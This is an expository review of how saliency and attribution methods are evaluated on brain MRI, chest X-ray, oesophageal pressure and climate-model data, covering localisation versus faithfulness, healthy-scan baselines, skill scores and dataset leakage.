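A widely used collection of brain scans contains 3,064 slices from 233 patients, each showing one of three types of tumour, with a mask of the tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, predicted the type with high accuracy from images that contained no information about the tumour itself. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.) They attribute this accuracy to the way radiologists selected two-dimensional slices from the full scans. A pituitary tumour, for example, grows at the base of the brain, so a slice at that level is a clue to the tumour type even when the tumour is covered.

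In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used this dataset to study Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), a method that trains a network on its own explanations. CGC adds a training penalty that is small when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image matches the original image's map, flipped or cropped in the same way, better than it matches the maps of other images. CGC does not use the tumour masks.

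They trained a ResNet-50 network with and without CGC, keeping all of each patient's slices in either the training or the test data. The table gives averages over five such splits. The last measure removes whole regions of the image in order of their average score.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
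| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation measures improved, while the three faithfulness measures gave conflicting results. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the two properties separately and not treat a gain in localisation as a gain in faithfulness. Their results support this more clearly than they suggest. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, so the difference between them is 0.37 for both networks. This is what one would expect if the new network were simply more confident about incomplete images.

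The experiment could still have missed a small change in faithfulness, because insertion and deletion scores varied by 0.06 to 0.07 between the splits. It also compares two networks, not two explanation methods applied to one network. Training with CGC may have made the network rely more on the tumour, in which case the more concentrated map would accurately describe a different model. Covering the tumour and comparing how far each network's confidence falls would test this. Akter and colleagues also did not measure how consistent the maps are under flips and crops, which is what CGC trains for. They recommend that other studies directly measure the property they train for.

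Without CGC, the network classified 95 per cent of the pituitary tumour slices correctly, but only 3 per cent of the map's total score fell on the tumour. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels quickly and sharply lowered the network's confidence, giving a deletion score of 0.07. This could mean that the network uses the tumour's surroundings, as the work of Wallis and Buvat would suggest. But the insertion score was also low, at 0.43, so the network may instead have low confidence in "pituitary" for any damaged image.

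Accuracy on this dataset can also be misleading when slices from the same patient appear in both the training and the test data. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, trained four networks with this overlap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the three tumour types, was 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher than when they kept the patients separate. Akter and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the data by patient, but that does not remove the clues in the choice of slices.

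### A healthy version of the same scan as the baseline

Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to pixels that match the baseline, so a black baseline is a problem when the disease appears as a dark area. In a pneumothorax, for example, part of the lung's normal pattern is missing, and in pressure recordings from the oesophagus, low values can indicate that the muscles are not contracting.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, propose using a healthy version of the same patient's scan as the baseline. No such scan exists, so a generative model produces one from the original. They tried a variational autoencoder, which adjusts a compressed description of the scan until a classifier labels the scan healthy, and a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while steering towards a healthy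 result. The table shows how much of the Integrated Gradients score fell outside the marked region.

| Baseline | Gullet pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred input | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 training images (Expected Gradients) | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |
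| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |

Every row uses the same classifier and attribution method, and every map computed with a single baseline image satisfies the axioms. Changing only the baseline shifted as much as 24 percentage points of the score into or out of the marked region.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the baseline differs from the input only in the diseased pixels, all other pixels score zero. The six-pixel model behaved the same way when its baseline changed only the object, so the proof does not show that the classifier ignores the rest of the scan. If a classifier detects a pneumothorax by the chest tube and the generated healthy scan keeps the tube, the tube scores zero and the map cannot reveal the shortcut.

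However, the maps depend on more than the difference between the two scans. When Geiger and colleagues used that difference as the explanation, 97 per cent of it fell outside the marked region on chest X-rays, compared with 85 to 88 per cent for Integrated Gradients, so the network's gradients must account for the improvement.

Geiger and colleagues describe their maps as more faithful, but they do not rely on deletion tests to show this. Deleting pixels in the order given by a map restricted to the marked region did not quickly reduce the classifier's confidence on any of the three datasets. They suggest that the classifier may use information outside the region or that the altered images may confuse it, but their experiment cannot separate these explanations. The results therefore show better localisation but leave open whether the maps are more faithful. A healthy baseline is still a good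 choice for a doctor who wants to know which differences from a healthy scan influenced the prediction, but a poor one for a developer looking for shortcuts the classifier has learned.

### Predicting the decade from a temperature map

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, compared explanation methods for a network that assigns global maps of annual average temperature to decades. The maps come from 40 runs of a climate model with the same greenhouse-gas scenario but slightly different starting conditions. Each run covers 1920 to 2080. Climate researchers already know the date of each map, but they want to learn which regions indicate how far warming has progressed despite natural variation.

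The choice of method can change the explanation. For the year 2068, DeepSHAP and a version of LRP called LRP-z gave scores of opposite sign to parts of the North Atlantic, where the climate model predicts a patch of cooling.

Bommer and colleagues trained a fully connected and a convolutional network and tested explanation methods on five properties. To make the measures comparable, they converted each result into a skill score, which is 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect result. For example, if a random map scores 0.8 on a measure where 0 is perfect, a method that scores 0.2 has a skill of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The table summarises the results for the fully connected network. NoiseGrad averages gradient maps over small random changes to the weights, and FusionGrad changes both the weights and the input.

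| Property | Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP-z | Gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad, FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | high | high |
| Faithfulness | best, with skill up to about 0.6 | lower, and negative on one measure |
| Sparseness | better | worse |
| Parameter randomisation | lower | best, with skill up to 0.99 |
| Localisation | low | low |

The conflict between faithfulness and parameter randomisation probably arises only because the methods in the middle column multiply the gradient by the input. This brings the scores closer to what faithfulness tests measure, but the map then still shows the pattern of temperatures when the weights change. The multiplication causes another problem in climate data, where zero stands for the average temperature at a location. Any location at its average temperature then always scores zero.

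Some tests were poorly suited to the task. One randomisation test compares the map for the correct class with the map for another class and penalises similarity. Here the classes are decades, and neighbouring decades have similar temperatures, so accurate maps for them should also be similar.

The localisation test used the North Atlantic as the marked region, and every method scored low. Bommer and colleagues suggest that the region may have been the wrong size or in the wrong place. The region was hard to choose because nobody can outline the evidence for a decade the way a radiologist outlines a tumour. The test was also partly circular, because the earlier study that identified the North Atlantic as important used LRP to do so.

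They advise researchers who are choosing a method to decide which properties matter for the task, calculate skill scores for those properties and then compare the methods. Localisation matters less if nobody can name the relevant region in advance. Parameter randomisation is crucial for networks whose parameters have a physical meaning. For their own task, they wanted maps that are stable across the climate model's runs, faithful, concise and sensitive to the network's parameters.

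Bommer and colleagues chose LRP-z for the fully connected network and suggested using SmoothGrad alongside it. The scores alone did not determine this choice, since input times gradient and Integrated Gradients did about as well as LRP-z. The researchers had to accept a relatively weak result for parameter randomisation, one of the properties they had asked for. Their procedure shows this compromise, which a single overall ranking would hide.

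They conclude from the LRP-z map that the network depends heavily on the cooling patch in the North Atlantic. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the region's low localisation scores. A more direct test would be to replace the temperatures there with average values and check whether the predicted decade changes.

### Other datasets and networks

Each of these studies used between one and three datasets, and some results differed between datasets. In the randomisation test of Arun and colleagues, the gradient and SmoothGrad failed on pneumothorax but passed on pneumonia, although both datasets consist of chest X-rays. Geiger and colleagues found that a black baseline gave better localisation than a blurred one on brain scans but worse on chest X-rays.

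In the climate study, the rankings also depended on the network. Similar methods scored well on both networks for faithfulness and parameter randomisation, but not for robustness, sparseness or localisation. The positive-only rule of LRP localised best on the fully connected network and second worst on the convolutional one. All the temperature maps came from one climate model, so the study cannot show whether the rankings would hold for another climate model or for real observations.

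Retraining a model on the same data can change the result. Akter and colleagues used a single random seed, which fixes the random choices during training. In Li and Oluwadare's first experiment on the same brain scans, DenseNet-121 was more accurate than ResNet-50 when they kept the patients separate and less accurate when patients overlapped. This reversal did not recur when they used new seeds.
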